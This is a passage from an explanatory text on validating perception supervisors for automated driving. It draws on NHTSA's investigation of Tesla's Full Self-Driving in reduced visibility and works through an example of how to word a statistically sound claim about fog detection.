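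### The investigation of Tesla in reduced visibility

In October 2024, the US road safety regulator NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), after four crashes in reduced visibility. FSD uses only cameras to perceive the road and requires the driver to supervise it. Its "degradation detection system" is a perception supervisor in commercial use, and is meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

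On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. The agency found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

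These findings are about individual crashes. The general claim that the degradation detection system fails to recognise a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately is still an allegation. NHTSA writes that the data "raise concerns" about both the original system and the updated one, and in its later letter to Tesla it uses the term "alleged defect". Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the nine crashes, because there is no crash report when the system warns a driver in time and no crash follows.

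Tesla's position is known mainly through NHTSA's summaries. Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024, and its own analysis is that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a much weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented them, and Tesla does not expect that it would have affected the other six. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA also cites a public statement from April 2025 in which Tesla said that "direct photon-counting", a new way of reading the camera sensor, eliminates the problem of glare.

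The latest official step is NHTSA's letter to Tesla of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Tesla's answer was due by 12 August and does not appear to be public. Chakraborty (2026) reports in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* that an engineering analysis is required before the agency can seek a recall. In mid-October, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, 2026) described the analysis as still under way.

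The letter shows what a regulator wants to know about a supervisor. For two versions of Tesla's detection system, NHTSA asks for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences, the alarm threshold, and the number of examples of fog, glare and airborne dust in the training, validation and test data. It wants performance figures broken down by severity, measured for example by visibility range or fog density. It asks about updates meant to reduce false detections and needless braking, and whether they changed the number of misses. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. An image test can't detect a change like this, because the supervisor may raise the same alarms while fewer drivers notice them.

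NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility also differs from the one used in most test sets. It covers conditions that the car cannot clear itself, and the agency notes that wipers may deal with ordinary rain and headlights with darkness. A test that counts every rainy or dark image as an outlier would therefore not measure how well a supervisor detects reduced visibility as NHTSA defines it.

### What a reviewer should ask for

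SMIRK and the Tesla investigation suggest some requests that would expose problems an average score hides.

1. **The requirements as they stood before the test.** The reviewer should compare each limit in the results with the original document, which is how the 1% and 3% in the SMIRK case come to light.
2. **Counts for each condition and each kind of road user.** These should include the correct perception outputs that the supervisor discarded. SMIRK's average of 3.2% hid a much higher rate for the construction worker.
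3. **Times as well as alarms.** NHTSA asks how long the system takes from the moment an obstruction comes into view until it recognises the problem, alerts the driver and disengages. Suppose recognition takes 1 second, the alert follows after 0.5 seconds and the driver needs 2 seconds to brake. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 105 m before it begins to slow down. If the visibility is 100 m, a process that starts when a stopped car comes into view is already too late.
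4. **The evidence for the simulator.** This means the software version, the comparison with real measurements and the conditions that the comparison covered.
5. **A plan for the period after release.** Hodge and colleagues point out that the safety case has to remain valid throughout the system's life, and that the car should log any violation that would invalidate it. The manufacturer should say in advance which observations would make it withdraw the claim. It also needs records good enough to find them, which Tesla's account of its own data calls into question.

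### Wording a claim about fog

Suppose a manufacturer writes that its supervisor "detected 95% of simulated fog scenes" because it raised an alarm in 190 of 200 scenes. If the scenes are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from 91% to 98%. But if they come from 20 simulated drives of ten scenes each, and all ten misses are from one drive, the evidence is closer to 19 successes in 20, and the interval runs from 75% to almost 100%.

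So the sentence supports only the conclusion that this supervisor, at this threshold, usually raises an alarm in this simulator's fog. A supervisor that raises an alarm on every image would have done better by this measure. The manufacturer has to add at least three results.

The first is real fog. Suppose the supervisor raised an alarm in 10 of 12 recorded foggy drives. The interval for the alarm rate is wide, from 52% to 98%, so 12 drives are too few to confirm or contradict the 95% figure.

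The second is false alarms. After two false alarms in 300 hours of normal driving, the manufacturer can state with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about one in 48 hours, provided the alarms occur independently and the 300 hours are representative.

The third is what the car does after an alarm. Suppose the manufacturer runs each of the 200 simulated scenes twice in closed loop, once with the fallback switched off and once with it on, and 60 runs end in a collision without the fallback and 18 with it. Collisions fall by only 70%, although the supervisor detects 95% of the scenes. In 6 of the 18 remaining collisions the supervisor raises no alarm, in 9 the alarm comes too late, and in 3 the emergency stop causes the collision.

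The claim could then read:

> In daytime fog with a visibility of 50 to 100 metres on dry highways, the supervisor raised an alarm in 190 of 200 simulated scenes (20 drives) and in 10 of 12 real drives. We fixed the threshold before the test. In 300 hours of normal driving, it raised two false alarms. In simulation, the supervisor and its fallback reduced collisions from 60 to 18 in 200 runs, and caused 3 of the 18. We have not tested the fallback in real fog. These results apply to the listed versions of the camera, perception network, supervisor, fallback and simulator.

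This wording includes no claim that the car is safe in fog. With 18 collisions in 200 runs, it clearly isn't, and the manufacturer should exclude such fog from the operational design domain. The results may still support a smaller role for the supervisor, as a backup when the car runs into unexpected fog. To justify even that role, the manufacturer would have to estimate how often that happens and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.
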